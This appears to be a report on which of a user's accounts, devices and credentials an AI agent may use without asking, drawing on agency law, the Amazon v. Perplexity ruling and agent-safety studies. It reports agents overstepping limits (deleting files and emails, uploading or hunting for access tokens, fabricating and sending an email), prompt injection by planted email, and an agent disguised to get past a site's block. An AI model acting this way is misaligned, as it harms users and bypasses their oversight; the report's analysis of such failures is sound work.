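# Which of a User's Devices and Accounts an AI Agent May Use Without Asking

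## What an agent can reach and what it has been allowed to use

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools, whereas a chatbot only writes text. An agent can search the web, send an email, move files or fill in a checkout form. Companies now sell agents to the general public as well as to programmers. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide in December 2026, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Other agents run directly on the user's laptop.

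An agent needs resources to act on or through, such as files, devices, accounts, logins, and payment methods. Its reach is everything it is technically able to use, and its permission is what someone has allowed it to use, which may be much less. People rarely spell out the difference when they hand over a task, so someone (the user, an employer, or the company that built the agent) has to decide which resources the agent may use simply because it was given the task, which it should ask about first, and which it should leave alone.

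### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent can open a file or click a button only through other software. Anthropic's Claude documentation describes the process in *How tool use works*. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one takes. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

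The harness is the program that surrounds the model and runs its tool calls. Because every action passes through it, the harness can also block a call or ask the user before running it. Printing a ticket might take two calls, one to find the file and one to send it to the printer, and the harness could stop either.

An agent's reach depends on whose access the harness uses when it runs a call, which is usually the user's. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code, its agent for programming and other command-line work, can run any command that its user could run. When the user connects it to the Chrome browser, it also shares the browser's login state, so it can open any site where the user is already signed in, including Gmail and Google Docs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* adds that the agent pauses at a login page and hands over to the user. This limits what the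 agent can reach, but not on sites where the user is already signed in, because no login page appears there.

An agent working in a user's session can do whatever that session can do, including use the mailbox, without anyone granting it access separately. The mail service treats the agent's clicks as the user's own.

Settings can narrow this. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a menu in the ChatGPT desktop app where the user chooses which desktop programs the agent may operate and reviews the websites it may visit. Narrowing seems to help: David Kohlbrenner's team at the University of Washington found that browsers which gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. Kohlbrenner's advice was not to trust browser agents yet with a browser that holds the credentials for an email or bank account. (A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds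 it act in an account.)

### Anna's journey to Leeds

Anna tells the agent on her laptop, "Get me to Thursday's meeting in Leeds and print the tickets." The agent can reach many of her devices and accounts through the laptop.

| Resource | What puts it within reach |
|---|---|
| Anna's personal mailbox | An open browser session |
| Her employer's calendar | An open session in her work account |
| A rail account | A saved login |
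| Two payment cards | Saved card details |
| A cloud drive that she shares with her family | An open connection to the drive |
| A printer | The laptop's own device settings |
| A webcam | The laptop's own device settings |
| An old file containing an access token | Anna's right to read her own files |

Her request refers to only one of the eight, the printer, and only through the verb "print". It doesn't specify which train, which card, how much to spend, or where the agent should look up the meeting's start time.

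### Stated permission, implied permission and none

Stated permission covers what Anna put into words, so the agent may print the tickets. Implied permission follows from the task, the circumstances or past dealings. The agent may look up train times, for example, because it can't do what she asked otherwise. Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, has a counterpart called implied authority. The agent has no permission beyond these two kinds. It may not decline Anna's other invitations for Thursday, even if a clear day would make the trip easier, because nothing in her request allows it.

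Most of the difficulty is in the middle category, because users leave so much unsaid. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on pairs of harmless programming tasks that were identical except for one block of text stating what the user consented to. The agent went out of scope 17.1% of the time without that text and never with it. In one scenario, the user asks for a casual tidy-up of five files, one of which holds the only copy of a set of live passwords and keys. Three of the four agent products tested deleted that file.

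The 17.1% comes from programming tasks and should not be applied to train bookings. Still, an agent that kept to a written boundary crossed it fairly often when it had to infer the boundary. That is relevant to Anna because she will not write out a consent block every time she wants a train ticket.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives one strict rule for how an agent, or whoever checks its actions, should interpret the user's silence. The article describes a setting in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The reviewer must find that the user authorised an action, not just that the action relates to the user's goal. Whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, that rule would stop Anna's agent from picking a train. It is workable in Claude Code because most routine work, such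 as reading files and editing them inside the project, goes ahead without this review. An everyday assistant needs a similar split between steps that are plainly part of a task and steps that need some further sign of consent.

An agent also needs permission for the means it uses to reach a goal. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of methods for keeping agents within bounds, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that different paths to one goal may use different resources, and that "permission for one path need not cover another". Anna's agent could learn the time of the meeting from the work calendar or by searching her personal mailbox for the invitation, but the search would take it through her private correspondence. Permission for one step along a path also need not cover the next. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it,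 so permission to read Anna's ticket does not by itself allow the agent to send it to anyone.

They also describe permission for a task as part of the user's own authority, passed on under conditions and within any limits an organisation sets. Anna cannot pass on authority she does not have, which is a problem for two items on her laptop, since the calendar belongs to her employer and the drive is partly her family's.

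An agent oversteps when it acts outside the permission it was given, whether or not harm follows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Emily checks at once and finds that she has lost nothing of value. The paper still counts this as a failure, because the agent took a decision that Emily had kept for herself, and because a user may have to answer for what an agent does in her name. Emily might have approved each deletion if asked, but she could only confirm that by going through the mailbox afterwards, which is much of the work she had hoped to hand over. An agent with the same habit will also, sooner or later, guess wrong about what a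 user would approve.

### Why neither extreme works

The simplest way to keep an agent within its permission is to make it ask about everything, but answering would take Anna at least as long as buying the tickets herself. She could get an approval prompt (a request from the harness to allow or refuse one action) for opening the calendar, loading the rail site, filling in each field of the booking form, making the payment, saving the file and printing it.

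Asking before every action doesn't fully protect the user either. People stop reading prompts when there are many of them, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the assigned tasks and 7 overreached. One group was prompted to approve every action, and roughly four in ten of the overreaching actions still went through, judging by the differences Yan reports between groups. Another group set standing rules beforehand and mostly chose "ask". In that group, participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The day was only a simulation, and people may look harder when the money and the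 emails are their own. On the other hand, a busy agent would produce far more than 18 prompts over a week.

At the other extreme, the user lets the agent use everything it can reach without asking. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists a manual mode that asks before each action, an automatic mode that reviews actions in the background, and a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which the agent acts without pausing and without automatic checks. The guide reserves the last mode for when the user completely trusts every action, file and app involved. Even so, Anthropic prohibits the agent from making purchases or permanently deleting files in any mode.

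Past incidents justify the caution. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Each agent had access to the systems involved. If an agent on Anna's laptop treated access as permission, it could use the webcam and the old token even though its job is to buy a train ticket.

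A vague request pushes the user towards this second extreme even if no settings change. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything" and recommends enabling only the apps that the current task needs. Anna's request is much narrower, since it names a destination, a day and an end product, but it still leaves the agent to work out most of the means.

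### Four reasons an agent may take a harmful action

In March 2026 Anthropic set out four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. One is overeager help, in which the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes further than the user would approve. For example, if the employer's calendar has signed Anna out, the agent might search her laptop for another way in, find the old token and try it. Anthropic's log records a similar case, in which an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking.

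An honest mistake is different because the agent misjudges what its action will affect. Anna's agent might save the tickets to a cloud folder that it thinks is private, when her whole family can open it.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message that the agent then reads as an instruction. For example, an email in Anna's mailbox could contain an instruction to forward her booking confirmation to a stranger, and an agent that opens the email might follow it. Such an attack can do more damage when the agent can reach more. Google's Chrome security team warns that a compromised agent with unrestricted access to a browser puts the data on every logged-in site at risk.

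The fourth reason is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might copy Anna's token for later use unrelated to Leeds. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

Overeager help and honest mistakes are the main concern here, and Anthropic aimed its reviewer at these two. Both can happen without an attacker, and both are hard to spot because the action looks like sensible problem-solving. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that they deserve the attention. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injected text (17.6%). The researchers designed the tasks, so the figures don't measure how often each kind of pressure comes up in daily life, but they do suggest that agents would still overstep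 if there were no attackers. The four causes also share at least a partial remedy, because a harness that blocks use of the token does so whatever led the agent to try it.

### The order of the decisions

Whoever decides what Anna's agent may use has several decisions to make, and each depends on the one before. They start with what Anna requested and what that implies, including the cases where her own permission would not be enough. Next they consider each resource separately, since a mailbox, a webcam and a payment card raise different issues. Once they know what the agent should be able to use, they can limit its access to that, which security engineers call least privilege. The agent will nearly always still have more access than it needs, and how it handles the excess depends on how its makers trained the model and what instructions it has. A few actions will remain doubtful, and either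 Anna or a second model in her place has to approve or refuse them. Testing whether the agent stays within its permission comes last, because the permission has to be settled before anyone can test against it.

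## What permission a task implies in law, and when the user's permission is not enough

Courts have long interpreted instructions as short as Anna's when people gave them to other people. In agency law, the principal sets the task and the agent carries it out. This report says "human agent" where "agent" could be mistaken for software. American lawyers usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarises case law but is not itself a statute. Anna's booking would fall under English law, which also recognises implied authority but has its own statute on computer misuse. The American rules and cases are useful for reasoning about her trip, but they wouldn't decide a dispute over it.

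### What a task authorises

Under Section 2.01, a human agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act, and the belief rests on something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, teaching material for law students, tells readers to check both points separately. An assistant may feel sure that Anna would enjoy a night in a Leeds hotel, and may even be right, but has no authority to book one unless something she said or did suggested that she wanted it.

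Under Section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal names or implies, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Lawyers call authority for the named acts express authority, and authority for the necessary or incidental ones implied authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* gives three examples. A driver delivering a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. A mechanic told to fix the brakes needs no separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket. An auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

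*Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a law textbook, gives a practical reason why the law is this generous. If agents had only express authority, describing the job would take too much effort, and outsiders would hesitate to deal with them. So courts infer the rest of an agent's authority from the relationship between the parties, the customs of the business, the circumstances, the wording of the agreement and what the agent knows about the assignment. On this view, Anna's agent may pick a train. Anthropic's rule for its reviewer is much stricter, because it treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised.

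Section 2.02 also has a rule for ambiguous words. If the human agent knows what the principal means by them, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty to the principal. Suppose Anna says "Get me to Thursday's meeting" without mentioning the trip home. If she has used the same phrase for five earlier trips and wanted a return ticket each time, an assistant who knows this may buy one. A new assistant should probably ask whether she wants one.

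An act that looks authorised can have an additional effect that wasn't. In one of the casebook's problems, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager believes the job includes nothing more. One cheque has a term on the back that makes endorsing it a release of all claims against the publisher. The casebook leaves the answer to the student, but under section 2.01 the manager seems to have no actual authority to release the claims, because the manager doesn't believe the photographer wants them released. A rail checkout can pose the same problem if one button both buys the ticket and signs Anna up for marketing emails.

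Apparent authority depends instead on whether a third party believes that the agent has authority. Under section 2.03, that belief must be reasonable and traceable to something the principal did. Suppose Anna introduces a human assistant to a travel office as the person who books her trips. She later tells him to spend no more than £80, but he buys a £140 ticket there. The travel office never heard about the limit, so it can probably hold Anna to the purchase. The assistant has still broken his duty, under section 8.09, to act only within his actual authority.

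Designers of AI agents can easily confuse actual and apparent authority. When a rail site accepts a saved login and a saved card, this shows that the rail company is willing to deal with whoever is using them, not that Anna wanted the purchase. Payment law determines who bears the cost of an unwanted purchase. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, much as a saved login keeps working after Anna has told the agent to stop using it.

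### Consent shown by conduct

Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as trespass and battery, has a similar rule about consent. Under section 892 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, conduct that another person reasonably takes for consent is as effective as actual consent. The classic case is *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1891. A ship's surgeon was vaccinating passengers bound for Boston. Mary O'Brien told him she had already been vaccinated, he replied that it had left no mark and that she should have another vaccination, and she held up her arm. She sued for assault and lost, because the surgeon could go only by her behaviour, whatever she privately felt.

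Consent of this kind covers only the act in question and others substantially like it. The law professor Orin Kerr gives the example of *Douglas v. Humble Oil & Refining Co.* in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a June 2026 post at Reason. A business owner gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed his pets while he was away. The employee later used the key to enter for another reason, and the court held that this was a trespass.

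It would be a stretch to treat Anna's open mailbox as consent to the agent's using it. O'Brien held out her arm to the surgeon in front of her, whereas Anna stayed signed in for her own convenience, probably before she installed the agent. Connecting the mailbox through the agent's own settings is much better evidence of consent. Even then, as with the house key, if she connected it so that the agent could sort newsletters, she did not agree to a search of her private letters for a meeting time.

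### Five questions for a designer

These rules suggest five questions about any act that the user did not mention.

1. Is the act needed for the task? It counts for little if a narrower act would do the job as well.
2. Is it usual for tasks of this kind? Custom is what lets the auctioneer accept bids.
3. Has the user accepted it before? Past dealings show what the user means by an instruction, but only if the user noticed the earlier act. Silence about something Anna never saw is not acceptance.
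4. Would the user object? Actual authority rests on what the principal wants, so a likely objection should outweigh favourable answers to the other questions.
5. Has anything changed? Under section 3.09, authority ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Thursday's meeting moves online before the agent has paid, it should not buy the ticket, even though Anna has not withdrawn her request.

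Two of the resources on Anna's laptop give quite different answers.

| Question | Signing in to the rail account with the saved login | Saving the tickets to the family's shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Needed? | Perhaps not, if the site sells to guests | No, because the printer can use a file on the laptop |
| Usual? | Yes, assistants commonly book through a traveller's account | Not for a work trip |
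| Accepted before? | Yes, if Anna knows that earlier bookings went through it | Only if she has kept tickets there before |
| Would she object? | Unlikely, if the agent only books | Possibly, because the tickets show her family where she will be |
| Anything changed? | The company may have locked the account or barred AI agents | Someone outside the household may have joined the drive |

The agent can reasonably treat the request as permission to use the rail login, even though it may not strictly need it. That permission covers booking this journey, but not changing the password or browsing Anna's past trips. The agent should not use the shared drive, because saving there adds nothing to the task and exposes her movements to other people. Asking her about it would only waste her time.

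Of the grounds for inferring permission, need is the most likely to mislead an agent. Suppose the employer's calendar has signed Anna out and the old access token is the only technical way back in. The agent needs the token in a narrow sense, but assistants don't ordinarily try old keys they find, Anna has never accepted anything like it, and she would quite likely object. She could also give the meeting time herself in a few seconds, so the agent should ask her for it and doesn't need to ask about the token.

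An agent will sometimes answer these questions wrongly, much as Claude Code misjudged unstated boundaries in the tests by Qu and colleagues. A designer can reduce the guesswork by deciding predictable cases in advance, such as whether bookings go through the rail account, and leaving the model to judge only the rest.

### How far the comparison with a human agent holds

Strictly speaking, Anna's AI agent is not an agent in law. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency requires one person to agree that another will act for them, and the other person to agree to do so. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", or tools, because a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations.

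The doctrine is still a good guide to design because it deals with the same practical problem, a short instruction to someone who must fill in the details, and courts have applied it in many cases. It also depends less on the agent's state of mind than it first appears to. Section 2.01 refers to the agent's belief, but that belief must be reasonable, and under section 2.02 the test is what a reasonable person with the same information would believe. Wu cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that programs have no intentions, so the law should judge whoever uses them by an objective standard. A designer can similarly ask whether a sensible assistant, shown everything the agent had seen, would have thought that Anna wanted the act, without having to work out what the model believed.

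If anything, treating the software as an instrument makes it more important to read permission carefully. A principal can sometimes disown what a human agent did without authority, but Anna would find it harder to disown what her own tool did.

The comparison with a human agent fails because software owes no duties. A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit (section 8.01), must not use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes (section 8.05) and must stay within the authority given (section 8.09). An assistant who breaks these duties can be fired or sued, as software cannot, and this is part of why the law can leave so much to the assistant's judgement. Wu instead treats the company that provides the software as the legal agent, arguing that the provider, rather than the software, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. Anna could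 then sue the provider, but it has its own commercial interests and will not be reading her request when the software acts on it.

A designer should therefore give software somewhat less implied permission than the law gives a human assistant. If the five answers are clearly favourable, the agent can go ahead. In doubtful cases, where a trusted assistant might use discretion, the agent should ask. This means it will ask Anna some questions that a good human assistant would not.

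### When the service objects

The rail account belongs to Anna, but it runs on the rail company's computers, and the company may not want AI agents there. Most American case law on this concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. It also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

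In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power offered a single page that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. One of its promotions triggered messages to its users' friends within Facebook. The users had agreed, but Power carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held Power liable because it needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

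The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search, though his department's policy forbade searches for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that depends on whether a person can enter a given part of a computer system, whatever their reason for entering. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put part of a system off limits or whether contracts and policies can too, a question that is important for AI agents.

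*Amazon v. Perplexity* tested both precedents. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI company, released Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks for something from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a user-agent string, a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

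Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban before trial, after indicating that the matter was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", the distinction drawn in *Power Ventures*. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that the appeals court suspended the order on 16 March, the day before it was due to take effect.

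On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, began with the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That means a person, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel reasoned that Perplexity had not used this tool to gain access either, because access means entering a computer system, and only the user's browser had exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's machine and sent instructions back to it. The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

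The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of aiding it, and Judge Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. Amazon's claim under California's similar statute failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

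The panel ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access, so it did not reach the question of whether Amazon's refusal took away authorisation. *Power Ventures* still stands on that point. The panel also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort and whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one gaining access. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service.

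On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues. Miller (2026) reported in May, in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*, that Judge Chesney had set the trial for 27 September 2027.

Anna's agent resembles Comet because it runs on her laptop and uses her browser. An agent with its own computer in a data centre, like OpenAI's dots, does not resemble Comet, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result may differ if an agent contacts a site directly. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid such direct connections and to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does. This distinction is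 odd from Anna's point of view, since she could give two agents the same instruction and get the same ticket from each, yet the law could treat them differently because of where the software ran.

### Should a service be able to refuse?

Wu wants courts to consider whose task the software is carrying out instead of where it runs. They would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task inherits the user's right to enter. The service could rebut this by showing that a particular access served the ends of the agent's provider, for instance if the provider used Anna's session to collect fare data for its own product. Kerr had earlier proposed something similar for shared passwords. He once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments, and he regards her as fully authorised while doing that. In his view, someone who uses a password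 for their own purposes has no more authorisation than someone who stole it.

*Van Buren* gives Wu some support. If breaking a workplace policy on the purpose of a search isn't hacking, then using software that a website's owner objects to probably shouldn't be either, since the user was already allowed on the site. Wu also cites *Oracle v. Rimini* (2018), in which a support company downloaded Oracle's materials for Oracle's own licensees, using automated tools that the terms of use prohibited. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of California's statute because the company was allowed to download the materials, even though its method was prohibited.

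The presumption has a gap for overeager agents. Wu limits the inherited rights to the user's task and acts necessary or incidental to it, but the exception applies only when the provider pursues its own interests. Suppose Anna's agent, looking for a discount code, reads two years of messages in her rail account. It has gone beyond her task, but the exception doesn't apply because the agent was trying to help her and the provider gained nothing. Treating the access as Anna's seems right in a dispute between her and the rail company, even though the agent overstepped what she had asked of it. A rule about who counts as a hacker can't settle what a user has permitted, so a designer shouldn't use it for that.

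The case for letting services refuse agents starts from the burdens that automated visitors impose on others. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists heavier server loads, weaker signals for detecting fraud, and exposure of other people's data. The paper uses an economic model to compare three arrangements. If the platform has a veto, users and agent companies hold back from building on it, because once they have spent the money, the platform can threaten to block them and demand a share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, agent companies spend too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Under the compromise, certification, an agent that meets checkable standards (such as explicit authorisation, revocability, audit records and rate limits) gets protected access, and the platform may turn away the rest. The paper's simulations use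 assumed values, so they illustrate the argument without measuring real effects. Still, the comparison suggests that the case for a veto may be stronger on a social network full of other people's messages than on a site that sells train tickets.

Services also have commercial reasons to refuse. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), notes that Amazon earns money from advertising, product placement and upselling, which all matter less if people shop through an AI company's interface. Wu adds that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' sites. Goldman, a law professor, is torn. In a comment on the August ruling, posted beneath McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), he asks why the law shouldn't back up Amazon's clear wishes. He accepts that server operators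 need the power to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to invoke it too broadly.

The disagreement is sharpest over agents that disguise themselves to get around a block. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time, and the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed its user-agent string to get around the block. Wu would excuse this, arguing that the customers' logins were still valid and that the block was only a contract term written as code. Zhang and Xu also favour some right to delegate, but would not extend it to automation that bypasses security systems or overrides access controls. The Supreme Court has not endorsed either position, since *Van Buren* left the underlying question open.

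A designer can decide how an agent should respond to a service's refusal without waiting for the courts, because the refusal also bears on what the user wants. Even if the CFAA never applies, a site can close an account or sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn lost to hiQ, a data-collection company, on the CFAA question in 2022, but Ropes & Gray recount that LinkedIn later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Wu found no sign in the record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant, though Amazon's terms allow this. Still, Anna could lose her rail account and any tickets stored in it, and she has not agreed to risk that for one booking. If a ticket office told a human assistant that it would not serve assistants, the assistant would normally go back and tell her.

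An AI agent should likewise identify itself honestly, stop when a site clearly refuses it, and let Anna decide whether to book by hand or use another seller. This gives services some of the veto that Wu opposes, and will hurt users most where only one company sells what they need. But otherwise the agent would be risking Anna's account on an unsettled point of law. The agent can avoid the issue for part of the task by looking up train times on public pages, since the Ninth Circuit held in the hiQ case that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

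### Employers, families and shared accounts

Anna does not have the right to share everything she can open. Her employer gave her the work account for her job, and in law she is the employer's agent when she uses it. Section 3.15 lets an agent appoint a subagent only if the agent has authority to do so. Anna's AI agent cannot be a subagent because it is not a person, but the same reasoning applies. Her permission to read the work calendar does not automatically allow her to let another company's software read it.

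The employer may well have agreed, by supplying the agent, approving it in a policy, or knowingly letting staff use such tools. If not, the purpose of the trip doesn't settle the matter. Looking up a work meeting serves the employer, so Anna is hardly misusing confidential information for someone else's benefit. But an agent that works from screenshots, as Comet's does, may send a whole day of colleagues' appointments to an outside company to find one start time. If the employer has forbidden this, section 8.09 obliges Anna to comply, and she can't waive that duty by clicking "allow" on an approval prompt.

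Anna is unlikely to be committing a crime if she gets this wrong. *Van Buren* concerned a breach of workplace policy, and Wu cites a 2025 decision, *NRA Group v. Durenleau*, in which another federal appeals court declined to extend the CFAA to violations of computer-use policies. The court reasoned partly that employers have other remedies, which include claims for breach of contract and negligence. Her employer could also discipline her. Unless the agent has some sign that the employer allows it into the calendar, it should ask Anna when the meeting starts, since she can answer in one line.

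The family drive is a different case, because the family members share it as equals. The casebook has a similar problem. The adult members of a family each own part of a piece of land, and they authorise the head of the family to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber there. May she transfer ownership of the land to the tenant on their behalf? Open Casebook doesn't answer this question either, but the transfer is hard to justify under section 2.02. Giving up the land is a far bigger step than settling a dispute about a lease, and nothing suggests that the relatives had it in mind.

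A shared drive often lets every member delete everything, so its settings don't reliably show what each member has agreed to. If Anna shares a drive with her family, she can add and remove her own files without asking anyone, and she can let an agent do that for her. But if the agent deletes her brother's photos to make room, sends an outsider a link to a family folder, or passes everyone's documents to an AI service, it affects people who have not been asked. So does a webcam recording that captures someone else in the room.

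For acts like these, Anna's "yes" to an approval prompt is only part of the permission the agent needs, just as the users' agreement was only part of what Power needed. The agent usually can't ask her relatives or her employer directly, so it can either leave the shared resource alone or tell Anna whose agreement is missing and wait until she has it.

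## Online accounts and stored logins

Five of the eight resources Anna's agent can reach are online accounts or credentials for them. For each one, the designer has to decide whether the agent may access the account and, if so, what it may do there.

### How the account came within reach

The best evidence about entry is what the user did to put the account within the agent's reach.

If Anna names the account, as in "Check my work calendar and get me to Thursday's meeting", she has explicitly given the agent permission to enter it. That leaves only the question of what the agent may do there.

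A user may have already connected an account to the agent for the kind of task she is now requesting, for example by linking a travel account when she set the agent up to book trips. That earlier permission covers the request, so the agent can use the account without asking.

If a user connected an account for one purpose, such as sorting newsletters in her mailbox, the agent should ask before using the connection for anything else. An agent can easily read too much into an earlier approval. Anthropic found that when its reviewer model let a dangerous action through, the model had usually identified the danger but treated a related request or approval as consent.

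If the user never connected an account, and the agent can get in only because her browser is signed in or has saved the password, the agent should stay out by default. The exception is an account that serves a single purpose, when the user's request is for that purpose. For example, a request to book a train points fairly clearly to a rail account. The exception doesn't cover a mailbox, because it holds everything from receipts to medical results and no ordinary request extends to all of that.

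Connecting an account also leaves a record. When a user links a mailbox to an agent, the mail service usually shows a consent screen under OAuth, a standard that gives a program access to an account without giving it the password. The screen lists the operations the program is requesting, and the service then issues a token for them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats this as the main way for people to give agents authority over consumer accounts such as email. The consent screen does not appear when an agent clicks through the user's own browser.

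A consent screen usually lists operations but not their purposes, so "Read your email" covers newsletters and private letters alike. The user's request may not help much either. South points out that a button click or a completed form clearly shows software what the user wants, whereas a sentence or a forwarded email thread leaves the agent to work out how much authority came with it. A designer can reduce the guesswork by asking for the purpose when the user connects the account and storing the answer where the harness can check it.

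### Reading, changing and speaking for the user

An agent logged in to an account can read its contents, change them, or speak in the user's name. Speaking here means any act that other people will take as the user's own word, such as sending an email, accepting an invitation or agreeing to a site's terms.

Permission to read a mailbox does not include permission to send from it. Reading gives information to the agent and to the company that runs it, but changes little in the mailbox. A sent message goes to someone who has every reason to think the user wrote it and who may act on it, and the user usually can't take it back. Reading also doesn't normally require sending. For example, an agent can find out when a meeting starts without writing to anyone.

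Being able to both read sensitive data and publish externally is riskier than having either ability alone. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets one party do either but not both. A harness that checked each ability separately against a list of allowed ones would miss the problem, because both are on the list.

Even permission to send one message doesn't cover sending a different one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on its testing of the model, describes a task in which the model had to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox. The model sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented details, and sent it. The user had wanted an email sent but had never seen the one the recipient got.

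A message that an agent sends through Anna's open session also carries no sign that software wrote it. South argues that agents should stop impersonating users in this way. Under proper delegation, the agent would prove what Anna had authorised and remain identifiable as separate from her. If a service doesn't support that, the agent can at least show Anna the text before sending it.

An agent's reading needs limits too. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action as overeager if it changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as the folder that holds a user's keys for remote logins. A mailbox belongs on any such list because it receives password-reset links and one-time login codes, so an agent that can read Anna's mail can often get into accounts that she never connected.

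Some changes to an account are easier to undo than others. A label on a message is easy to remove, but a deleted thread may be gone permanently. Some changes also send messages to other people. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar, for example, typically notifies everyone invited. The agent should judge such a change by its effect on those people, regardless of how the app labels the action.

| How the account came within reach | Reading | Changing | Speaking for the user |
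|---|---|---|---|
| The user named it in the request | What the task needs | What the request asks for, and small reversible steps towards it | Only the message or booking requested |
| The user connected it for this purpose | What the task needs | Usual changes that the user can undo | Ask, unless the user included this when connecting it |
| The user connected it for another purpose | Ask | Ask | Ask, and show the exact text |
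| The user never connected it | Stay out, unless the account exists for this kind of task | Only what the task itself requires, under the same exception | Only the transaction requested, under the same exception |

These defaults assume that the account is the user's own. A work or family account may need someone else's agreement as well.

### Credentials the user hands over, stores or leaves lying around

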